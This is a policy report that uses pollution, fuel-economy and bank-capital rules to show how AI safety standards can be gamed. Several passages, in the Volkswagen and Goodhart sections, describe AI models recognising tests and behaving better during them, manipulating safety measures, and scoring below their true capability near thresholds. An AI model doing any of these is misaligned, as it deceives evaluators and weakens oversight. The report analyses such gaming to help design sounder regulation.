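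EPA must review each standard at least every eight years and revise it "as necessary", taking account of new practices and technology. The law does not require EPA to repeat the 12% calculation, so a standard changes only if officials decide it should.

### A check on the remaining risk

A limit based on the best-performing plants can still allow dangerous emissions if even those plants pollute heavily. Congress therefore added a backstop. Within eight years of setting a standard for major sources, EPA must assess the remaining risk and tighten the standard if it does not give the public an ample margin of safety.

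This is the old wording, but EPA now applies it using numbers from a 1989 benzene rule for the extra lifetime cancer risk of the person most exposed to a plant's emissions.

| Industry (invented) | Remaining lifetime risk | What EPA does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 in 10,000 | Must reduce it to 1 in 10,000 or less |
| B | 5 in 100,000 | May require a reduction after weighing cost and feasibility |
| C | 5 in 10 million | Does not have to act |

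If risk is proportional to emissions, industry A must cut its emissions by at least two-thirds, even if no plant has yet done so. EPA's numbers resemble the UK's nuclear limits, but the UK limits apply to each year of a plant's operation. EPA's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 over a 70-year lifetime is about 1 in 700,000 a year, which makes it about 70 times as strict as the UK's.

The backstop has a serious weakness, because the law requires EPA to assess the remaining risk only once. For example, in 2006 EPA finished its risk review of commercial sterilisers, which treat medical equipment with ethylene oxide gas. Ten years later, a new EPA assessment found that the gas was much more likely to cause cancer than the agency had thought. EPA carried out a second review and tightened the rule in 2024, arguing that the law did not forbid another review. Harvard EELP's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026)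 explains this reasoning.

In March 2026 EPA proposed the opposite reading, that the 2024 review was unlawful and the agency could not go beyond its 2006 review. It also argued that sterilisers could not meet the 2024 standards in time and that closures would endanger the supply of medical equipment.

The two readings can lead to very different results. Suppose EPA had estimated a risk of 5 in 100,000 at its only review, and scientists later found the gas to be ten times as potent as EPA had assumed. The true risk would be 5 in 10,000, five times EPA's upper limit. Under the 2026 reading, EPA could not carry out a new risk review in response. It could still require better technology at the regular eight-year reviews, but only the risk review requires it to act when the risk to people is too high. A risk limit for AI would have the same problem if developers checked a model against it only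 once.

### How the programme loosened

Officials have also disagreed about the line between major and smaller sources. From 1995 EPA applied a policy called "once in, always in", under which a plant that became subject to the strict standards stayed subject to them even if its emissions later fell below the threshold. EPA withdrew the policy in 2018. A new EPA rule restored part of it in 2024 for seven especially persistent pollutants, but Congress repealed the rule in 2025.

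Suppose the strict standard forced a plant to cut its emissions of one pollutant from 30 tons a year to 3. The plant can now be reclassified as a smaller source if it accepts a limit just below 10 tons, and its emissions may then be able to triple. Supporters of the change argued that it rewards companies for cutting pollution. This is plausible for a plant emitting 12 tons, which has a new reason to get below 10, but the change only gives the plant already at 3 tons room to pollute more.

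EPA can also undo its own revisions. In 2024 it tightened the standards for mercury and other toxic metals from coal-fired power stations. In February 2026 it repealed parts of that update, leaving the older standards in place. The Congressional Research Service reports that EPA expected the repeal to save the power industry hundreds of millions of dollars and to increase emissions of mercury and other heavy metals.

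Exemptions were the most abrupt change. Section 112 allows the president to exempt a plant for up to two years at a time if the technology to meet a standard is unavailable and the exemption is in the interests of national security. No president had used this power before 2025, according to *A Free Pass to Polluters* by NRDC, an environmental group that opposes the exemptions. President Trump then used it seven times in a year.

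In March 2025 the Trump administration invited companies to apply by email for exemptions from air quality rules. Olalde (2026), in *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules*, found from about 3,000 pages of correspondence that more than 180 facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico received exemptions. EPA told him that its air quality experts had played no meaningful role in choosing the facilities. According to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker*, 41 of the facilities that gained two more years to comply fell under the ethylene oxide rule.

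A standard based on the best-performing 12% of plants should make it hard to argue that the technology is unavailable, since some plants already use it. The argument is more plausible against a standard made stricter than that to address the remaining risk. But this difference protects the public only if somebody checks each claim before granting an exemption.

### Old plants under rules for new ones

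Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covers existing plants, which normally have up to three years to comply with a new standard. Other parts of the Act put their strictest requirements on new plants. When EPA revises its section 111 standards for new plants, it must consider what plants have achieved in practice. An old plant can avoid these standards until its owner substantially modifies it.

Setting stricter standards for new plants than for existing ones makes political sense, because it is cheaper to design a clean plant than to rebuild a dirty one, and future plants don't yet have owners who might object. But it also gives companies a reason to keep their old plants running.

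Suppose an old plant emits 10 tonnes a year and a new one may emit 2. If the owner replaces the old plant now, total emissions over the next 30 years will be 60 tonnes. Suppose instead that regulators first tighten the limit for new plants to 1 tonne a year. This makes new plants more expensive, so the owner waits five years before replacing the old one. Total emissions are then 5 × 10 + 25 × 1 = 75 tonnes, a quarter more than under the looser limit. The stricter limit would reduce pollution only if it delayed replacement by less than about three years and four months.

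The law is meant to limit this by requiring a new review when a company makes major changes to an old plant, but people dispute what counts as a major change. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an EPA rule on this question, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process* reports. Industry had argued that earlier rules discouraged upgrades by making them too expensive, while environmentalists called the change a loophole for large polluters, according to Guillén (2026), *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*. Both effects are possible, because a review that makes upgrades expensive may also stop a company from replacing a dirty boiler.

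A rule covering only new AI models would likewise give developers a reason to keep upgrading old ones. The problem would probably be smaller, because developers replace their models within months or a few years, while a power station can run for half a century. But a model that anyone can download may stay in use indefinitely.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan applies a moving standard to products. Since the late 1990s, its Top Runner programme has used the most efficient product on the market to set the next target for cars, air conditioners, refrigerators and other goods.

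For cars, the government sorts models into weight classes and finds the most fuel-efficient one in each, leaving out those with alternative engines. It then sets a target some percentage above that model's performance, to take effect several years later. If the best car in a class travels 18 kilometres per litre and the government adds 5%, the target is 18.9. A carmaker must meet the average target for the mix of cars it sells, so an efficient model can offset an inefficient one.

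A target based on one existing product is demanding but clearly close to achievable. It depends heavily on that product, and a carmaker that improves its best car can make its own next target harder to meet.

Carmakers found that they could meet fuel-economy targets more easily by making cars heavier, because the target dropped at the start of each heavier weight class. Before the government revised the schedule, a car weighing just under 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while one weighing exactly 1,520 had a target of 10.5. Adding 20 kilograms to a 1,500-kilogram model would therefore lower its target by nearly a fifth.

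Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for signs of this in data on all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year. They estimated how many versions there would have been at each weight if the targets had had no steps, then compared this with the actual number. The table shows three of the steps in the old schedule.

| Weight at the step | Target just below the step | Target at the step | Versions at the step, compared with the estimate | Average weight added |
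|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 kg | 17.9 km per litre | 16 km per litre | 2.4 times as many | 104 kg |
| 1,520 kg | 13 km per litre | 10.5 km per litre | 3.8 times as many | 115 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 km per litre | 7.8 km per litre | 8.5 times as many | 121 kg |

The best evidence that the rule caused the clustering came in 2009, when the government introduced a new schedule with narrower weight classes and the clusters moved to the new steps. A sudden change in customer demand is unlikely to explain a shift to exactly those weights.

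Ito and Sallee estimated that carmakers had made about 10% of models heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. The extra weight wastes the fuel the rule was meant to save and makes a car more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars. Ito and Sallee calculated that 110 kilograms raises the chance of a car being involved in a death by about 0.02 percentage points over its life. They valued a life at $9.3 million, which gives a cost of about $2,000 per car. If 10% of the 5 million cars sold each year were affected, the total would be about $1 billion a year.

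That total is rough because they had no sales figures and assumed that the heavier models sold as well as the rest. Their estimates of added weight are more likely to be too low than too high, because they assumed that no carmaker moved a model up by more than one class.

Weight classes still had a purpose, because a single target for all cars would have cost the makers of large cars far more than the makers of small ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based targets were more efficient than a single target unless companies could trade credits earned by beating the single target. Trading spreads the cost without giving companies a reason to make cars heavier.

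The carmakers in this study exploited the fixed boundaries between vehicle classes, not the process for updating the targets. A moving standard for AI would have the same weakness if it set easier targets for some types of model and let developers classify their own models.

### When pollution per unit falls but the total rises

An intensity target limits pollution per unit of output, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. Total pollution is intensity multiplied by output, so growth in output can cancel out a large fall in intensity. The table shows how total pollution changes when intensity falls by 45%.

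| Output | Total pollution |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Falls 45% |
| Up 50% | Falls 17.5% |
| Doubled | Rises 10% |
| Tripled | Rises 65% |

If pollution per unit of output falls by 45%, total pollution still rises when output grows by more than about 82%. In 2009, for example, China promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. It exceeded the target, but its economy grew so much that its total emissions still rose by more than half.

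Intensity targets have two advantages over limits on total pollution. If a factory's output falls by 20% in a recession, its total pollution also falls by about 20% without any effort to make it cleaner. The factory gets no credit for this under an intensity target. An intensity target also lets a clean factory grow, which is useful if that factory takes business from a dirtier one.

Many measures of AI safety are intensities too. One is the share of disallowed cyber requests that get past OpenAI's safeguards, which fell nearly fivefold with Astra. If the number of disallowed requests then rose sixfold, more would get through than before. This would still count as progress under a trajectory-based standard that compared only rates.

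### Volkswagen and the gap between laboratory and road

A carmaker can evade exact limits on exhaust even when every new model has to pass a test. Volkswagen did this with software in its diesel cars that monitored signs such as steering, speed and air pressure to recognise the official laboratory test, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The company admitted in September 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

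Engineers could not have found this with the official test, however carefully they ran it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group with no power to punish anyone. Regulators followed up on the results and eventually got an explanation from Volkswagen.

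AI models that recognise tests create a similar problem. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, so investigators could find it and prove intent, but a model might learn to behave better during tests without anyone at the company planning it.

Carmakers in Europe could create most of the gap between laboratory and road emissions without illegal software, by fitting test cars with low-resistance tyres, running them in favourable conditions and using generous allowances in the test procedure. The ICCT found that new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in official tests in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. Official emissions fell from roughly 170 to 120 grams per kilometre over the same period, a cut of about 30%. Adding the gap to each figure gives on-road emissions of about 185 and 170 grams, a cut of only 8%.

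The pattern was similar for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars. Europe cut its limit from 500 milligrams per kilometre in 2000 to 80 in 2014, but the ICCT estimated that real emissions fell only from about 1,000 to 600. Cars went from emitting twice the limit to more than seven times it. Each cut gave carmakers a stronger reason to exploit the test, which regulators left largely unchanged.

Europe began requiring on-road emissions tests in 2017. At first it allowed new diesel models to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit in these tests. This was a large concession on paper, but diesel cars had been emitting much more than that on the road. Newer diesel cars are far cleaner in real use.

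These cases are strong evidence against predictable tests but weaker evidence against fixed limits. Japan's moving targets also relied on official tests, and in 2016 Mitsubishi Motors admitted falsifying fuel economy data for 625,000 small cars. Its engineers had been under pressure to match a rival's figures.

### Which of these conditions AI development meets

Fixed limits worked best when regulators had enough evidence of harm to choose a number and could measure pollution during ordinary use. Moving standards required less evidence of harm, but regulators needed many similar plants to compare, and the worst plants had to be able to copy the equipment of the best. Under both approaches, regulators also needed time to find and correct mistakes.

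| Condition | Environmental rules | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence linking exposure to harm | Decades of health data, sometimes badly wrong | Some for everyday harms, almost none for catastrophes |
| Measurement in ordinary use | Instruments on chimneys and cars | Possible for misuse and cheating, if outsiders have access |
| Many similar firms | Often dozens of plants in an industry | A handful of developers |
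| Methods that others can copy | Filters, scrubbers and cleaner processes | Misuse filters and security, but no proven method for aligning much stronger models |
| Time to correct mistakes | Reviews every eight years | New models within months, and some harms may be permanent |

The small number of developers would weaken a rule like section 112. Suppose six developers' models answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 9% and 20% of dangerous requests. Because there are fewer than 30 firms, the limit for existing models would be the average of the best five, or 4%, which three of the six already meet. Under the rule for new plants, every new model would have to match the best, at 1%. Because developers replace their models so often, this stricter rule would soon cover most models in use. But the standard would then depend on one company's result, which might reflect only a weak model or a lenient test.

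An eight-year review would also be far too slow. If regulators had set a standard when OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, the first review would have been due in 2026. Shorter intervals would help with harms that build up gradually, such as fraud, where regulators can count cases and tighten the rule. They would not help if the first failure were irreversible. The check on remaining risk would then have to come before a developer trained or used the model, when there would be the least evidence.

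Congress recognised a similar problem with chemical accidents. A gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and a standard based on the best plants' average routine emissions would not have prevented it. The 1990 law therefore deals with catastrophic releases separately. Companies that hold more than a set quantity of a listed substance must estimate the worst case, maintain a prevention programme and prepare an emergency response. An independent board investigates serious accidents.

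The law also imposes a general duty to identify hazards and prevent accidental releases, including for extremely hazardous substances not on the list. Most AI companies' frameworks have no comparable duty for dangers missing from their threat models.

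## Capital rules that scale with risk in banking

Banking rules let a bank take more risk if its owners put up more money to absorb losses, whereas most environmental rules limit how much a plant may pollute. The banking rules are the closest older equivalent of a rule that AI safeguards must grow with capability. Regulators have used them internationally since 1988, so there is good evidence of how banks respond.

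### How required capital grows with risk

Suppose a bank has lent out 100, using 92 from depositors and 8 from its owners. The 8 is its capital. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the owners' stake falls to 3 and depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay 9, the bank can no longer pay its depositors in full. Owners may prefer to hold less capital than is safe, because they keep the profits from risky lending while the state, which insures deposits and sometimes rescues banks, bears part of the losses.

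The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank regulators, sets international minimum standards that national authorities write into their own rules. Its *Risk-based capital requirements* requires total capital of at least 8% of a bank's "risk-weighted assets", which the bank calculates by multiplying each asset by a risk weight and adding up the results. The table uses US weights from the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

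| Asset worth 100 | Weight | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| US government bonds | 0% | 0 |
| Most first mortgages | 50% | 4 |
| Most loans to companies | 100% | 8 |
| Unsecured loans more than 90 days overdue | 150% | 12 |

Banks must also hold a buffer of at least 2.5% above the minimum. A bank that dips into the buffer has to retain 40% of its earnings at first, and all of them once the buffer is nearly gone. In the US, a bank that falls below the minimum has 45 days to submit a recovery plan, and it may grow only as the approved plan allows.

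A minimum capital ratio is a fixed threshold, even though the amount of capital it requires grows with risk. A bank whose capital is only 5% of its risk-weighted assets fails the requirement, and it still fails if both grow by 10%. A trajectory-based standard would let it pass because its capital grew as fast as its risk.

The weak point of these rules is the risk weight. A bank must hold 8 of capital against a company loan of 100 at full weight. If it can halve the weight, it must hold only 4, although the borrower is no more likely to repay. The bank can then use the other 4 to support a second such loan. Losses of 4% on the 200 of loans would now wipe out its 8 of capital, compared with 8% on the original loan.

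### What German banks did with their own models

In 2007 a new version of the Basel rules, Basel II, let banks use their own models to set the weights. The most important input was the bank's estimate of the chance that a borrower would default within a year.

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the results in Germany, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks adopted their own models, but these were the largest banks and made about half of the loans.

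Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time. While a bank waited for approval, it still reported an estimate of each borrower's risk of default, but the estimate did not affect its required capital. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year, when a low estimate would reduce the required capital of only one of the banks. That bank's estimate was 22–29% lower on average. Raising a typical estimate by that much would increase the required capital from 5.2% of the loan to between 5.9% and 6.1%.

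In all five years, during both the recession and the recovery, borrowers defaulted more often than the banks had forecast in the estimates that affected capital. The estimates that did not affect capital were about right or slightly too high. Banks also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk, although the researchers had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts.

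The errors were largest for the loans that banks reported as safest. The table divides the loans that banks assess with their own models into four equal groups and shows the capital needed per 100 of unsecured lending.

| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults, as a multiple of those reported | Capital at the reported risk | Capital at the actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
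| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Banks had the most to gain from low estimates in the first group, because when risk is very low, a small cut in the estimate produces a large cut in required capital. Banks with little capital to spare also reported lower risk estimates than stronger banks did for the same company in the same year. These patterns are hard to explain as honest error.

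If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for their unsecured lending, an increase of 76%. This figure includes ordinary forecasting errors in a period that began with a severe recession, so the comparison of estimates for the same company is better evidence of the rule's own effect.

Banks do not seem to have revised their estimates for existing loans when the new rule began to apply to them. The bias was larger for loans made after the reform than for loans made just before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have become less inclined to record unfavourable judgements that a supervisor could not check, such as doubts about a company's managers. Banks could leave out such judgements without falsifying any figures.

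### The case for finer measurement

Crude weights also distort bank lending. Under the 1988 rules, a loan to a solid company needed as much capital as a loan to a struggling one, which paid higher interest. Suppose that, after costs and expected losses, a loan of 100 earns 0.8 a year from the solid company and 1.2 from the struggling one. With 8 of capital behind each loan, the returns on capital are 10% and 15%, so the bank prefers the struggling company. If an accurate model sets the capital at 5 and 12, the returns become 16% and 10%, and the bank prefers the solid company.

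The German data support part of this defence. Even at actual default rates, the safest group of loans needed 6.1 of capital and the riskiest needed 14.3, so a flat 8 would have been wrong for both. Models that supervisors had approved were also slightly better at predicting which borrowers would default than those still awaiting approval. Banks were therefore fairly good at ranking borrowers by risk, but they reported too little risk overall.

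Banks with their own models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies they rated as safe. Regulators had wanted to steer lending towards safer companies, but banks understated risk most on loans to the companies they rated as safe.

### Limits that do not depend on the bank's estimates

The leverage ratio compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. It is the clearest example of a backstop, a simpler second rule that still applies when the main one fails. The general US minimum is 4%, which the table applies to a bank with assets of 1,000, ignoring small differences in what counts as capital under each rule.

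| Average risk weight | Capital under the 8% rule | Capital under the leverage ratio | Capital the bank needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 25% | 20 | 40 | 40 |

Once the average weight is below 50%, this bank gains nothing by reporting even less risk. The leverage ratio also protects against mistakes by regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bought highly rated mortgage securities partly because they paid more than other assets with the same risk weight. The securities then lost far more than that weight implied.

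When the leverage ratio determines a bank's requirement, the bank needs as much capital for government bonds as for risky loans, so it has less reason to hold the bonds. In 2024, a stricter version of the ratio determined the requirement for five of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Regulators lowered it in 2025 from 5% to between 3.5% and 4.25%, depending on the bank. The Congressional Research Service points out that regulators could instead have raised the risk-based requirement, which would have made the leverage ratio a backstop again without reducing total capital.

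The Basel Committee's other repair is the output floor. A bank may use its own models, but its risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what the regulators' standard methods would give. In the Committee's worked example, a bank's own methods produce 76 and the standard methods produce 140. The bank must therefore use 101.5 (72.5% of 140), which raises its capital requirement from 6.1 to 8.1. If a company loan of 100 were a bank's only asset, halving the loan's risk weight would now reduce the capital requirement from 8 to 5.8 instead of 4.

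The floor applies to the bank's total, not to each class of assets. In the same example, the bank's models give 5 for one class, where the standard methods give 32. A bank could use an estimate that low without penalty if its other estimates were high enough to keep the total above the floor.

### Penalties for forecasts that fail too often

Trading results arrive every day, so supervisors can compare them with a bank's forecasts, a check known as backtesting. The bank reports its "value at risk", the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is an "exception". Under Basel's 1990s rule, a bank had to hold capital for trading risk roughly equal to its ten-day loss forecast multiplied by a number that depended on its exceptions over the past 250 trading days.

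| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.4 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.5 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

The latest Basel rules keep these zones, with lower multipliers and a different measure of loss.

An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 days, but chance alone will give it five or more about 11% of the time. A worse model, whose forecast fails on 2% of days, has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. Because one year's count can misclassify a model in either direction, the multiplier rises in steps in the yellow zone, and the bank has a chance to show that its model is sound.

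*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) used exceptions to look for deliberate under-reporting. It covers 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the US, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. Its design relies on the fact that a bank taking more risk should also raise its forecast, so exceptions should occur on about 1% of days whatever its level of risk.

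They found that when a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. This result allows for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that affected all of them. The banks' reports were least reliable in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when regulators most needed them. The same difference in capital then went with 4.35 more exceptions.

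Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank one standard deviation short of capital under-reported its trading risk by about 20%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, losses exceed a forecast that is 20% too low on 3.1% of days, which gives about eight exceptions in 250 days. The multiplier then rises from 3 to 3.75. Since 0.8 × 3.75 = 3, the penalty cancels the saving. But the bank keeps the saving until the exceptions build up, and if markets stay calm, it may never face the penalty, so under-reporting may still appeal to a bank that badly needs capital now.

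The line between the green and yellow zones provides a further test. Banks with two or three exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter, while banks with four to seven averaged 2.48. Adjusting for the bank, its capital and the quarter reduces the difference to roughly one exception. Begley and colleagues argue that the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change abruptly at this line but the bank's incentives do, because a bank that already expects extra scrutiny has less to lose. This evidence is weaker than the main result because only 24 observations were on the yellow side and exceptions tend to cluster in turbulent markets.

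The potential savings were modest for most banks. Capital for trading risk averaged 4.1% of the banks' core ("Tier 1") capital in 2008, so under-reporting that risk by a fifth would have saved about 0.8% of core capital on average, and about 2.7% at the most exposed bank.

The result of a backtest also depends on which profit figure the bank compares with its forecast. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The pernicious effects of contaminated data in risk management*, found that many banks used figures that included fees, commissions and intraday trading revenue. If a bank forecasts a maximum loss of 10, loses 12 on its positions and earns 3 in fees, its net loss is 9 and it records no exception. They estimated that including such income could make a poor model look acceptable and significantly reduce required capital.

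### How far the latest rules apply

The Basel Committee agreed on the output floor in 2017. Under the timetable from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, the floor was to start at 50% in 2023 and rise to 65% in 2026 and 72.5% by January 2028. But Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, acknowledges in its *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* that countries have adopted the 2017 reforms unevenly.

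| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 | Output floor |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Most rules in force since January 2025; new rules for trading risk postponed to 2027 | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030 |
| UK | Start date set for January 2027 | Rising to 72.5% in 2030 |
| US | Proposed in March 2026, not yet final | None in the proposal |

The US proposal is stricter than Basel in one respect and looser in another. It would stop banks from using their own models for credit risk and operational risk (losses from events such as fraud and system failures), so a floor under those models would be unnecessary. But banks could still use their own models for trading risk, and Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes that the proposal rejects the output floor there. Begley and colleagues found under-reporting in this area, so regulators would have to rely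 on other checks, such as backtesting and the leverage ratio.

American officials disagree about how closely to follow the international standard. According to *US blows the floors off Basel III*, Michael Barr, formerly the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, criticised the proposal's "downward deviations" from the standard, while his successor, Michelle Bowman, rejected "blind adherence" to it. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly, but she gave no date. Together with other recent changes, the US proposals would reduce the largest banks' core capital requirements by about 6%.

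National regulators face some of the same pressure as AI developers with competitor clauses. Canada introduced the floor in 2023, then paused increases in 2025, leaving it at 67.5% while it waited to see what other countries would do. Mondaq warns that other countries may respond to the US proposal by relaxing their own rules.

### A buffer that follows the growth of credit

The countercyclical buffer is an extra capital requirement for periods when lending grows unusually fast, because lending booms often end in heavy losses. National authorities usually set it between zero and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Banks get up to 12 months to meet an increase, but a cut can take effect immediately, so that banks can use the capital to keep lending in a downturn.

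The standard guide starts with the ratio of private credit to GDP and subtracts the ratio's long-run trend. The guide gives a buffer of zero if this gap is 2 percentage points or less, and 2.5% if it is 10 points or more. In between, the buffer is 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8, so a gap of 6 points gives 1.25%.

This is closer to a trajectory-based standard than the basic 8% rule is, because it depends on how fast credit has grown compared with the past. However, it requires more protection without directly limiting that growth.

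Economists have criticised the gap since the Basel Committee adopted it, mainly because it depends on an uncertain trend and can rise at the wrong time. The table gives invented examples.

| Situation | Credit as a share of GDP | Trend | Gap in points | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boom is under way | 150% | 144% | 6 | 1.25% |
| Later data move the estimated trend for the same year | 150% | 148% | 2 | Zero |
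| GDP falls by 5% while credit stays the same | 158% | 144% | 14 | 2.5% |
| The boom lasts so long that the trend catches up | 170% | 168% | 2 | Zero |

In the second row, a 4-point error in the trend is enough to remove the whole buffer. In the third, the guide gives its highest value in a recession, when authorities should be releasing capital. The last row is the most relevant to AI, because rapid growth counts as normal under the guide if it continues long enough.

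The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision calls the guide "a useful starting reference point" and leaves the decision to national authorities, who have often set buffers above or below it. The UK set its buffer at 2% in July 2023, and the Netherlands and Ireland later chose 2% and 1.5%, although the guide gave zero for all three. One reason to exceed the guide is that authorities cannot release a buffer they never built, and a crisis such as a pandemic can arrive without a lending boom. Canada went below the guide in 2017, keeping its buffer at zero with a gap above 10 points, though it created a separate buffer for its largest banks the next year. The US buffer has always been zero, but this is not necessarily a departure, since the guide also gives zero when the gap is small.

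### Balance sheets tidied for the reporting date

A bank can also satisfy a rule by looking safer on the reporting date. At the end of the second quarter of 2008, Lehman Brothers used short-term deals to move about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet and took them back within days, so its published accounts showed less borrowing than it normally had.

The extra capital requirement for the largest US banks still gives them a reason to shrink temporarily at the end of the year. The requirement depends on a score for how much damage a bank's failure would cause, which regulators calculate from year-end data, and it rises in steps of half a percentage point. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, each step adds $5 billion to the capital it must hold, so a bank just above a boundary can avoid that increase by shrinking briefly in December.

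The March 2026 proposal would replace year-end figures with averages and cut the steps to a tenth of a point, so the same bank would save only $1 billion by dropping one step. If a bank scores 110 every day except the last day of the year, when it scores 95, its year-end figure is 95 but its daily average is almost exactly 110. An average of four quarter-end figures would be much less effective, because the bank could lower its score just before each quarter-end.

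### What carries over to AI

In both studies, under-reporting was worst where banks had the most to gain from it. If AI developers respond the same way, their risk estimates will be least reliable when a model is near a threshold that triggers burdensome requirements and a competitor is about to release. A developer might also repeat the German pattern by ranking its models correctly by danger but placing them all too far below the threshold.

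The German study suggests a way to check for this. Two teams could assess the same AI model, with only one team's result able to trigger expensive safeguards. If that team consistently found less danger than the other, the incentive to avoid those safeguards would be a likely reason. For the comparison to be credible, developers would need to let in outside evaluators, and the supervisors who work inside large banks are one example of how to embed them.

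Backtesting could work for common AI failures. A developer could forecast the daily number of successful jailbreaks that would be exceeded on only one day in 100, and an outsider could count how often the actual number was higher. But if a developer put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 when it was really 1 in 100, there would probably be no catastrophe for decades, and the record would not reveal that the forecast was a hundred times too low.

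A rule based on trends would have the same weakness as the credit gap. If AI progress doubled in speed and stayed there, the faster pace would eventually count as normal under a trend that kept updating. Anthropic's July 2026 threshold partly avoids this by also comparing progress with the fastest rate the company has seen without significant help from AI, a benchmark that later AI-driven progress cannot raise.

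The greatest difference between banking and AI is that one euro of capital absorbs one euro of losses, whether they come from mortgages, fraud or a bad trade. A supervisor who distrusts a bank's model can require 9% capital instead of 8%, and the bank can comply by selling shares or keeping its profits. Safeguards against AI risks are not interchangeable in this way. Filters against misuse, however good, do not stop a model from evading its developer's control, and a developer cannot turn investors' money into a known amount of alignment.

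Even capital can't be measured perfectly. When Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, calculated its regulatory capital, US rules let it leave out $1.9 billion of losses on securities it was holding for possible sale. But accountants could measure those losses. Most disputes in banking are about how to measure risk, while AI regulators would have to measure both the risk and the protection against it.

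Capital also helps after something has gone wrong, because a bank that misjudges a borrower and loses the money can still repay its depositors. If an AI developer misjudges a model and it helps someone release a deadly virus, the developer has no comparable reserve to make up for the deaths.

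## How each kind of standard can be gamed, and what outside checks change

German banks under-reported risk most where doing so saved them the most capital, and Japanese carmakers made cars heavier where extra weight qualified them for an easier target. Economists' general explanations for both behaviours help to predict how AI developers might respond to each kind of rule.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control behaviour. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, only one of which requires anyone to cheat.

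- **Regressional:** choosing the best score also selects for luck. Suppose a developer trains five equally safe versions of a model, tests them all and releases the one with the best safety score. If the test's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will on average score about 2.3 points better than it deserves.
- **Extremal:** a measure can work over the usual range and fail outside it. Among ordinary models, a low rate of cheating may show good behaviour, but the very lowest rates may come from models that recognise the test.
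- **Causal:** a measure can go along with safety without producing it. Careful companies may employ more safety researchers, but a careless company won't become careful by changing job titles.
- **Adversarial:** someone with a different aim manipulates the measure, as Volkswagen did with its test-detecting software. In AI, the model itself could do this as well as the company.

Honest developers can run into the first three problems, so an inspector who looks only for dishonesty will miss them. For example, retesting the winning version on fresh questions would remove the effect of luck, even if nobody suspected the developer of dishonesty.

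### Bunching and the ratchet effect

When a duty begins at a fixed line, cases tend to cluster just on the favourable side of it, which economists call bunching. Ito and Sallee could detect bunching in Japan because they had more than a thousand versions of cars to examine each year, but a frontier developer might release only four models in a year. If honest scores landed just below a threshold one time in five, at least two of the four models would land there by chance 18% of the time, and at least three would 3% of the time. An outsider would therefore have good grounds for suspicion only if at least three of the four landed just below the threshold.

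A developer that deliberately trains a weaker model to stay below a capability threshold complies with the rule. It games the rule only if the model is more capable than its evaluation score indicates.

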